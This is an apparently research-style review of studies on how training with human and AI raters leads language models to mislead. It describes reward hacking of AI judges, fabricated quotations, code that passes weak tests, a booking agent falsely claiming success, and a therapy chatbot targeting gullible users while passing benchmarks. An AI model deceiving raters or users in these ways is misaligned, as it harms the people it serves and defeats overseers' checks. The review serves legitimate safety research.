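Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers, not for human approval. Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged the model's solutions from before training reliably, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. The decline was largest on questions that the model could not reliably solve. The model's solutions grew longer, working through each question in several ways, and were largely unintelligible late in training.

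Rater error can rise even if training never rewards a model for fooling anyone. Wen and colleagues measured a rise in error after training on a reward that imitated raters, but given Kirchner's result, it is unclear how much of such a rise comes from the raters' blind spot. Rater error also differs from the false positive rate, because it includes cases where a contractor rejects a correct solution that is unreadable.

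Kirchner and colleagues prevented the decline by also rewarding solutions that a much smaller model could verify. People then checked the model's solutions about as well as they had before training, but its accuracy improved only half as much as it did without this reward. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, proposes avoiding this loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems and a second to translate the solutions into a checkable form.

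### What AI judges let through

These older studies mostly tested people, but AI judges now supply much of the training signal. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training with AI judges and rubrics as widely used for open-ended tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers and found that AI judges mostly err by accepting bad work, while rules that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting good work. On one set of mathematics problems, an AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

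A judge given a reference answer can instead err toward rejecting right answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which graded legal answers against official ones, the judge accepted a wrong answer in 0.9% of all cases and rejected a right one in 10.8%.

The survey also has the most direct evidence on how difficulty affects judging. One judge that worked without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model but 83% of those from a stronger one. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. On hard problems, raters may therefore fail to reward honest work as well as let bad work through.

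*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives the fullest figures on what rubric graders miss. It uses its panel's majority verdict on each criterion as the standard.

| Grader | Medical: wrongly credited | Medical: wrongly denied | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly denied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
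| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |

These are shares of all verdicts. The false positive rate, which counts only criteria that the response failed to meet, must be higher.

In training runs with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B as graders, the weaker grader gave undeserved credit about seven times as often, but both made nearly the same mix of errors. In about 36% of the errors, the response met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In another 35%, the grader credited content that the response never stated, and in 29%, the response only contained a related idea or matched the general topic.

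LLM judges also struggle to detect missing content in clinical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the best configurations caught only 24.6% to 36.9% of the omissions that researchers had planted. Planted errors can also be too easy to detect. The same judge scored 0.939 on false statements constructed by the researchers, but 0.827 on a set curated by physicians.

Style seems to sway AI judges as well as people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o and a Polish examining committee gave similar marks for style and language in a legal exam. But GPT-4o missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee found, and gave inflated scores for substance.

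### Whether raters miss the same things

AI judges tend to repeat one another's mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that one specialised judge had got wrong with high confidence. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, where about 121 would have been expected. The human labels may have been questionable in some of these cases, but Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result from a study in which nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes. A panel of AI models, like the one behind the table above, may therefore miss errors that all its members share.

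People's mistakes overlap less with AI models' mistakes than the models' mistakes overlap with each other. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked people and four AI models to tell real from synthetic images of legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation in which images were judged correctly was 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, but 0.26 to 0.34 between people and each model. This task differs from rating answers, and there is less evidence from closer tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 found only one of four errors that a human evaluator had spotted in the presentation of research results, but it found three that the evaluator had missed.

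Combining checks is useful when they miss different errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents handling clinical tasks. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the faults and a majority vote of AI judges caught 87%, but together they caught 97%. The benchmark's own grader caught 91%, yet it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

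Having people check an AI judge is only a partial safeguard. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

Which tasks are hard to check may depend on the rater. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that an expensive judge praised a kind of bug that it also made itself, and that it solved the task in only one of three attempts. A cheaper judge solved it in all three and was not fooled by the same trick. With so few attempts, this is only an illustration, but if the pattern holds more widely, a model trained by AI judges could learn to mislead where a person would notice.

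### When training exploits a blind spot

How often a rater errs does not determine what training will do. Gupta and Joshi use a simple measure for random errors:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

For the mathematics judge above, J is about 0.5. If its errors were random, theory predicts that training would still favour right answers, but about half as strongly. It would favour wrong answers only if J were negative. A systematic error, which depends on some feature of the answer, is more dangerous because a model can learn to produce that feature. In one experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted answers with the keyword "python" reduced the trained model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

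Models have also left natural blind spots unexploited. The survey describes a widely used set of programming tests that accept some wrong programs. Training on these tests inflated the reward, but over 800 steps the amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow and accuracy on new problems did not fall. In the idealised calculation with two simple tests, by contrast, the share of wrongly accepted programs more than doubled.

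Exploitation did grow under rubric graders. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel of stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, but with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes one form such exploitation can take. As training went on, responses increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. An AI judge gave credit for some of these claims, but a person who looked for the derivation might well have noticed it was missing.

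## Training experiments judged by human raters, and the dispute over them

A model that exploits an AI judge may not have learned anything that would fool a person. Testing this requires people to judge a model's work before and after training. Wen and colleagues presented the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They found that people approved many more wrong answers after training. A later re-analysis found serious faults in the question-answering part of the experiment, where the model usually received too little text to answer correctly and the reward model received none of it. The experiment is still evidence that training can reward misleading where raters cannot see, but most of that evidence now comes from the programming results.

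### How the experiment worked

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2 to answer questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder to write programs. Both were small open models with about seven billion parameters. In earlier studies of misleading models, researchers had mostly told a model to deceive or trained it on deliberately flawed examples. Wen and colleagues did neither, because they wanted to know whether ordinary preference training would be enough to make a model mislead people.

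The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers cut each question's four possible answers to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, so random guessing would be right half the time. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it, but its true reward depended only on the choice.

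The researchers trained the question-answering model in two runs, each with its own reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgments of answers and arguments, made without a time limit. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and pick the better response. The third run used the programming task described earlier, in which the training reward was based on two tests. They ranked tests by how many of the original model's programs could pass them.

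The human raters were probably better than average. For the question-answering task, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. After a trial round they kept 35, mainly dropping those who agreed blindly with the model. For the programming task they kept 10 of 20 students, after removing people who cheated or wrote careless tests. Question raters had three minutes and could consult the passage, while programming raters had ten minutes.

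Raters also earned more for correct judgments. Those on the question-answering task earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Those on the programming task who were fully confident earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. Raters did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and no rater saw the same question twice.

### More approval without more correct answers

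Each rater gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. They sampled 250 questions for each run.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
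| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The approval and error figures together show which kind of rater mistake became more common. If correctness did not change, the increase in wrongly approved outputs is half the sum of the increases in approval and error. In programming, this comes to about 14% of all outputs, and wrongly rejected programs did not increase. With the task-specific reward, wrongly approved answers grew by about 11% of all outputs, but wrongly rejected ones also grew by about 5%, so some of the added error in that run came from raters rejecting correct answers.

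The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This rules out the explanation that the trained model failed on different questions, where mistakes are harder to see. It also leaves only about 100 questions per run, so each rate could easily be off by several points.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible raters had produced the result, and whether raters had made less effort with the trained model's work. Error rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so the result did not come from only a few raters. The statistical evidence is weakest in programming, where there were only ten raters and the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). As for effort, question raters used their full three minutes with both the original and the trained model, and programming raters spent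 slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The false positive rate in programming rose less in the experiment than in the earlier idealised calculation, in which the share of correct programs also doubled. In the experiment, that share hardly changed.

### How wrong work became more convincing

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. This evidence was often nonsensical or irrelevant before training, but looked like research afterwards. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with what appeared to be quotations from economic studies, including researchers' names and dollar figures. The rater agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

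The trained model also defended the same answer throughout its argument, whereas the untrained model sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which raters noticed. The trained model quoted real sentences from the passage selectively, so a rater who checked a quotation could find it and still be misled. Other arguments read smoothly but included a step that did not follow.

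In the programming cases that Wen and colleagues examined, raters usually wrote three to five tests. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test, while those from the trained model could pass them all. The model had never seen the raters' tests during training. It had learned to pass two simple tests per problem, and this ability generalized to other simple tests.

In one problem, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's program passed only 26.8%. The rater rejected the better program after its first test failed, and approved the worse one. (Both counted as wrong.)

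The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex branching, so raters had to rely more on their tests. They contained fewer obvious hazards too, such as code that could read past the end of a list. Avoiding such crashes is arguably a real improvement, but raters had been using these hazards as a quick sign that a program was wrong.

The model does not need to know anything about its rater for any of this to happen, as in the idealised calculation. A probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, failed to identify the misleading programs.

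### The same model trained on the truth

Kirchner and colleagues trained a mathematics model that became harder to judge even though its reward had no blind spot. The increase in false positives therefore needs to be compared with any increase seen in a model trained on the true reward.

Wen and colleagues trained such a model for both tasks and had people rate its outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had under the flawed rewards.

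The comparison is less informative for question answering than it looks. The true reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the model was not rewarded for explaining it well. Raters often found the explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, which counted as rejection. This can give a model a low false positive rate without making it more honest.

The programming comparison is better. Both runs rewarded programs for passing tests, but one required only the two simplest tests while the other required all of them. With the full set, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better. Most of the extra false positives in the original programming run therefore probably came from what the two simple tests didn't check.

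This doesn't necessarily contradict Kirchner's result, because Kirchner's contractors had 45 seconds to follow a written solution, whereas a programming rater with ten minutes can run a program without understanding it.

### What was missing from the question-answering runs

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more basic problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They had planned to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. When they ran the original code with the general reward model, they reproduced the basic pattern of rising training reward and somewhat lower accuracy. But their trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The released model from before preference training already answered B 88.5% of the time, which Wen and colleagues had not known.

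This led Chandna and colleagues to check what text the model was given. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average passage. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that the shortened one lacked the information needed to settle the question in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. GPT-4o isn't a perfect judge of this, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full text. Llama 2 could not have read every story in full, since its limit is 4,096 tokens, but the cut-off was only about an eighth of that.

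The reward model had even less information than that, since it received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the story. The task-specific reward model had also learned without the story. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the description of the experiment doesn't discuss leaving out the story or mention that the stories were cut.

These two faults reinforce each other. A model that cannot find the right answer can only guess, and a reward model without the story cannot tell a good guess from a bad one. Training can then improve almost nothing except the quality of the argument, so it is unsurprising that it produced better arguments for guesses.

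The faults also mean that in most cases the model had no way of knowing its answer was wrong, so the wrong answer was not a lie in the sense used here. It was still misleading, because the argument gave the rater unwarranted confidence.

In the control run, which Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward, correctness on the questions rose. Either that run used more of the text, or a model can learn to answer some of these questions without the relevant part of the story. The second explanation is possible because wrong answers written by people often have recognisable features, and GPT-4o was asked only whether the text settled the question unambiguously.

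Truncation was milder in programming. The code cut problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which affected roughly 30% to 35% of them, and limited the model's programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, but they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming effect. The control run gives another reason to doubt that explanation. It probably had the same length limits, which would have encouraged dense code there too, yet raters judged its programs well.

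### What happened after the repairs

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the run that used the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, that can read about 128,000 tokens. They also changed the prompts. The model now had to reason before answering, instead of answering first and then justifying the answer, and the reward model had to judge whether the answer was correct.

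| Run with the general reward model | Text available in training | Model and prompts | Accuracy after training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, by Wen and colleagues | Start of story for the model, none for the reward model | Llama 2, answer first | About 50% | Yes |
| Repaired | Full story for both | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | About 70% | No |
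| Repaired, but with the old text limits | Start of story for the model, none for the reward model | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Close to chance | No |

In the repaired run, training on the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to about 70%, while in the original run accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%. This fits the theory that what the rater can see matters, since the model had much more to gain from being right once the reward model could check the answer. But the repair also let the model read the story, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the rater can see.

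The last row is the most awkward for the idea that a blind spot is enough to cause misleading. The reward model again had no story and the model again had only the beginning of one, yet reward hacking did not return. Something about the newer model or the new prompts must have prevented it. Chandna and colleagues did not test which, and argue that the original result looks fragile either way. (Their numbering of the changes is inconsistent, as a reader pointed out in a comment, but their description of this run is clear.)

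That row shows that a blind spot need not make accuracy fall, but it doesn't show whether wrong answers became more convincing. They defined reward hacking as a rising training reward combined with falling accuracy. A model whose accuracy stays near 50% while its arguments get more persuasive does not meet this definition, even though it would mislead people more. Its accuracy would look much like that of Wen's original model, where accuracy changed by only about two points.

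Second, the new prompts describe a tool that marks whether each quotation occurs in the story. If this tool stayed active under the old text limits, the reward model could detect an invented quotation without reading the story. Inventing quotations was one of the main ways the original model misled people, so the blind spot would then have been smaller than in the original experiment.

The re-analysis has other limits, which its authors mostly acknowledge. They reran one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, on an academic budget. They argue that a model must hack the reward model before it can hack people, so the absence of reward-model hacking counts against the original finding.

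That argument is reasonable but incomplete. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly could still defend its wrong answers to the other 30% more convincingly than before training. The repaired run shows that accuracy can improve under this kind of reward, but no one measured human raters' false positive rate on its answers.

### Was the misleading "unintended"?

A version of the re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They describe the experiment as a model organism, meaning a model built to exhibit a problem for study, and treat the flawed rewards as part of the design. They still consider the misleading behavior unintended because they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception.

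They reply that truncation is common in popular training software. The largest AI companies may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but many other developers don't. They also reply that a reward model without the story stands in for a rater in a hurry, who cannot read a long article to verify every answer.

The point about hurried raters has some merit. At 250 words a minute, a person could read about 750 words in the three minutes question raters had, perhaps a fifth of a typical passage. But that person could still look up a quotation or read the most relevant paragraph, which a reward model without the story cannot do. Chandna and colleagues also note that, in the earlier debate research this design drew on, judges without the full text had other help, including opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations.

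The raters' limited time also doesn't explain why the model being trained saw so little of the story. It justifies limiting what the raters read, not hiding the answer from the model. The reply's only defence on this point is that truncation is common, but a developer who noticed that most training questions had become unanswerable would surely fix it.

Much of the dispute is about the word "unintended". If it means that the researchers did not ask for deception, Wen and colleagues are right. But their paper also presented the experiment as an example of what happens under standard, innocuous practices, and that description is hard to defend for the question-answering runs. A commenter on the LessWrong version made a similar complaint, and added that other researchers had cited the paper as a natural example of misalignment, not as a model organism. The commenter also had an AI model search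 the code. The search turned up possible bugs in the reinforcement-learning step, which the commenter had not checked.

Both sides agree that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users, but they question how much of it occurs in ordinary training on feedback from paid annotators.

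### How much of the result still stands

The criticism does not undermine the human ratings. Raters had access to the stories, which the reward model lacked, and they still approved 65% to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers. So persuasive habits learned from a reward model with no access to the evidence also worked on people who had some access. This is probably the most useful result of the question-answering runs for anyone worried about flawed rewards.

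Those runs cannot be used to estimate how much ordinary preference training misleads people. The 24-point increases in false positives apply to a situation where the model can rarely be right and the reward does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Real training may sometimes resemble this, for example on research questions too hard for both the model and its raters, but not when a competent developer trains a model to answer questions about a document.

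The programming result is better supported. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, the model could often do the task, and the true-reward control suggests that the two-test reward was the cause. But the result comes from only ten raters, one small model and a training reward that the researchers designed to imitate those raters. Rerunning the experiment with more raters and without the length limits would make the size of the effect much clearer.

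No later study appears to have done this, or to have repeated the human evaluation of the questions. The closest experiment, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), used an AI judge. Google DeepMind researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging whether each answer was right. The judge received the full problem and the full visible solution, so it wasn't missing information the way Wen's reward model was. But it could solve only about two-thirds of the problems, and the model in training could soon solve more.

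Accuracy rose to a peak of about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy to 77%. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, the model exploited it sooner. This is fairly good evidence that a weaker checker speeds up reward hacking, even when no text is hidden. Showing the judge two solutions to compare, which is closer to standard preference training, also led to faster hacking than showing it one.

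The tricks might not have worked on people. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's responses included comments that impersonated the judge. The model also learned to claim that problems were flawed and to use authoritative language. A person would probably be suspicious of a solution that contained its own verdict. The authoritative language could have worked, though, since confident language also makes people miss errors.

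There is some direct evidence that learning to fool a machine can help a model fool people. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model to write wrong solutions that a small AI verifier would accept. Over successive rounds, the mistakes became more subtle, and contractors with limited time became worse at judging the solutions. But the researchers warn that this pilot had design flaws, and the model was explicitly rewarded for convincing wrong answers. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that ordinary training teaches models to fool people.

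Training a model to persuade does not always teach it to mislead. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models that debated an opponent with models that argued alone, a setup known as consultancy. Training made the debating models more convincing to a judge about as capable as GPT-4, and it also led them to use more evidence from the text. The models that argued alone were less likely to learn such helpful habits. Both kinds of model were rewarded for persuading the judge, so the effect of that reward seems to depend partly on whether an opponent can point out bad arguments.

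### No test of whether misleading stays on hard tasks

The experiment by Wen and colleagues did not test whether a model misleads only where raters can't check it. Both tasks were difficult for raters, and neither the main results nor the additional studies in the appendices include an easy task or compare outcomes by difficulty. The published figures would therefore look the same if the trained models had become just as misleading on easy questions.

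The question-answering runs could hardly have taught a model to mislead only where it was not checked. The reward model never had the story, so it could not reliably reward true answers on any set of questions. Training only on unchecked work gives a model no incentive to learn to behave differently when someone checks.

Programming is more promising, because the two simplest tests are better checks for some problems than for others. A model gains almost no reward by misleading on problems where nearly every program that passes these tests is correct, but on problems with difficult large inputs it can get as much reward by misleading as by solving the problem. Comparing the model's behaviour on these two groups would be a first test of whether it stays honest where the tests reliably catch wrong programs, and the data may already exist.

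Even a clear difference between the groups would be hard to interpret. Suppose training teaches a model to write code that handles small inputs and to neglect everything else. Its programs will be correct when a problem has only small inputs, but wrong and right-looking when it has large ones. The model would appear honest on checkable work and misleading on the rest, although it applied the same habit to both. To rule this out, an experiment has to keep the task the same and change only what the rater can detect.

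## Experiments in which only some users can be fooled

A model can learn to mislead some people and not others only if its training includes both kinds. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) simulated a mix of users for a therapy chatbot. Some wanted help resisting a harmful impulse, and others wanted the chatbot to approve of it. Even when only 2% of users wanted approval, the model learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. This is the most direct demonstration that a model can learn to tell contexts apart and behave differently in each, although the two groups differed in what they rewarded, not in how well they could check an answer.

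### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

User ratings are free and reflect customer satisfaction, so developers have good reasons to train on them, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4o update. A rating is usually a thumbs up or thumbs down on one response, with no second response for comparison. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method related to direct preference optimization that learns from single responses marked good or bad.

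The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the current model talked to a second language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The opening situations came from a pool of about 128,000 written by a third model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. KTO then made replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely. The next round began with the updated model, and training continued until ratings stopped rising.

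This procedure can only reinforce what the model already writes, and the original model rarely wrote anything harmful, apart from some of its advice on risky choices. Yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Williams and colleagues suspect that KTO is good at picking up how subtle changes to harmless replies raise the rating. Repeated rounds would strengthen this effect, because each starts from a model that has already moved a little towards higher-rated replies.

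The experiments used four environments. In one, users asked for advice about a risky choice, such as skipping medication after an organ transplant. Those who took the risk enjoyed it, which could raise their ratings of later replies, and the model learned to leave out the dangers. In another, users asked political questions in language that revealed their views, and the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views. The other two, booking assistance and therapy talk, are more informative about when a model learns to mislead.

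### Bookings that failed out of sight

In booking assistance, a user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The model calls a booking tool, which always returns an error. The user sees the model's reply but not the error, much as in Lang and colleagues' example of hidden error messages. The simulated user dislikes errors, so a model that admits the failure tends to get a low rating.

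The trained model avoided admitting that a booking had failed by claiming success, trying to talk the user out of booking, or carrying on as if it had never called the tool. One user wanted an anniversary table at a rooftop restaurant whose reservation system was down. The error message warned the model not to provide false information, but the model said it had booked a table for two at 7:30 on the requested Friday. Average ratings in this environment rose from 2.9 before training to 8.3 afterwards.

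This is a clearer case of deception than Wen and colleagues' question-answering runs, because the model had just received an error message that contradicted its claim. But it is poor evidence that a model can work out what its rater sees, because Williams and colleagues told the model, in instructions printed in the study's 2024 preprint, that users could not see error messages and would not know about an error unless it mentioned one.

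The booking model also had no opportunity to learn which users it could fool and which would catch the lie. Carroll (2024) points out in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the project, that every user in this environment can be fooled, because none of them can verify what the model says at the time.

### Learning to target 2% of users

In therapy talk, users describe a temptation or a bad habit, such as gambling, drug use, theft or outbursts of anger. Williams and colleagues call a user "gameable" if harmful replies can get a good rating from them. They created gameable and non-gameable users by giving the rating model different instructions. For example, a gameable user would like the chatbot to affirm a decision to overspend, while a non-gameable user would like to be told not to.

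The chatbot also received notes on each user, presented as its memory of earlier conversations. In the main experiment, the notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model could use these notes to tell the two groups apart, which it had to do to treat them differently.

To illustrate what the model learned, the researchers wrote two nearly identical profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. The model suggested exploring the causes of his anger when the profile described him as receptive to feedback about it, but told him to yell at his staff and family more often when the profile described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible.

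The ratings show how much the mixture of users mattered.

| Therapy model | Average rating by gameable users | Average rating by non-gameable users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |

The model trained only on gameable users became almost useless to everyone else. It had learned to encourage harmful impulses in general, because no one in its training had given that a low rating. When 98% of the users in training were non-gameable, the model pleased both groups more than it had before training. It kept behaving well towards the majority because they continued to rate that behaviour highly.

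How strongly the model targeted the minority depends on the measure. The researchers' LessWrong post, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, reports that the amount of harmful behaviour towards gameable users barely changed with their share of the population. But in the ratings above, the model trained with 2% gameable users gained only about half as much with those users as the model trained on gameable users alone. Perhaps its replies were harmful enough to be counted but less enthusiastic than gameable users would have liked.

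The post also suggests that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up a tiny part of its training text. That suggestion fits the theory, which treats each recognisable kind of prompt separately. If it is right, a large product could have enough gameable users for a model to learn from even if they made up well under 2% of users.

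### When the notes don't say "gullible"

A model might already associate the word "gullible" with people who are easy to exploit. Williams and colleagues therefore tried four other ways of distinguishing the users, and in each case half the users were gameable.

In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users had a lucky red armband or a red stethoscope cover, while the others collected blue memorabilia or painted blue seascapes. The model learned to target users who loved red more quickly than it had learned to target gullible users. Describing someone as gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

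The experiment with colours also avoids a measurement problem in the main experiment. GPT-4o-mini judged whether replies were harmful, and for milder problems such as overeating, it counted encouragement as harmful only if it had read that the user was gullible. That could have exaggerated the contrast between the two groups in the main experiment.

The other three versions had no notes. In the first, the users' opening messages differed fairly clearly, and the model again learned quickly. In the second, the differences were subtle, and the model struggled to distinguish users after one message but did better after a second exchange. In the third, the opening messages were identical, so the model could learn a user's type only from the conversation that followed. In the last two versions, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

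A cue this weak probably wouldn't be enough to produce the 2% result. If a model had those error rates and 2% of users were gameable, only about 7% of its harmful conversations would be with gameable users, and the rest would get bad ratings. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the rates to change with the share of gameable users. They showed that a model can target a tiny minority when the cue is clear, and can use a subtle cue when half of users are gameable, but they did not test a subtle cue with a tiny minority.

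They also repeated the training with Gemma-2, Google's family of open models, at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour rose significantly at all three sizes, even though the researchers had tuned the training less carefully for these models. The finding that training on gameable feedback produces harm is therefore not limited to Llama. The Gemma-2 results do not include the test with 2% of users, so the evidence for targeting such a small minority comes from a single small model.

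### Why standard tests missed it

The researchers then ran their trained models on three public benchmarks, on which higher scores are worse. The first measures how much a model's quiz answers shift when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether its feedback on a poem or an argument becomes more positive when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third measures how often a model completes a sentence in a toxic way.

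| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, only gameable users | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable users | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on risky choices | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

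A developer who relied on these scores would have found nothing wrong with the model that targeted 2% of users, because it scored slightly better than the original model. But the therapy model trained only on gameable users scored worse on two of the three benchmarks, so the partition seems to have hidden a problem that the tests could partly detect.

The booking model also passed, but a partition cannot explain this because that model had learned to deceive everyone. None of the three benchmarks involves a failed tool call, so they didn't test for what the model did. Low scores can therefore mean either that a benchmark lacks the cue that triggers bad behaviour or that it measures the wrong behaviour.

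Adding the cue to the benchmark might expose a partition. In a comment on the LessWrong post, one of the researchers guessed that the scores would get much worse if every prompt included the character traits of a gameable user. A separate check supports this guess. One model, which had been trained on a mixture of users, strongly advised against trying methamphetamine when it had no notes about the user. When the researchers added two lines describing the user as overly dependent on the chatbot and inclined to treat its words as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug. When asked directly, it also said that recommending substance use is never excusable.

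Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. An attacker usually plants a backdoor, but here ordinary-looking ratings created one. An outside tester would have to guess the trigger. The company that trained the model could inspect conversations like those used in training, but a random sample of 100 would contain only about two gameable users.

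### What safety data and filtering changed

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed existing safety data, in which people had compared harmful and harmless responses, into every round of training. This had little effect on harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. However, it improved the benchmark scores, as the table shows, making a harmful model look safer than the original. This is probably because the safety data taught the model how to answer other prompts, while gameable users continued to reward harmful replies to their own prompts.

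The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving it a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of bad behaviour instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

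In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but was worried about reading so many subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the model didn't mention the error. It agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a short film or a trailer first.

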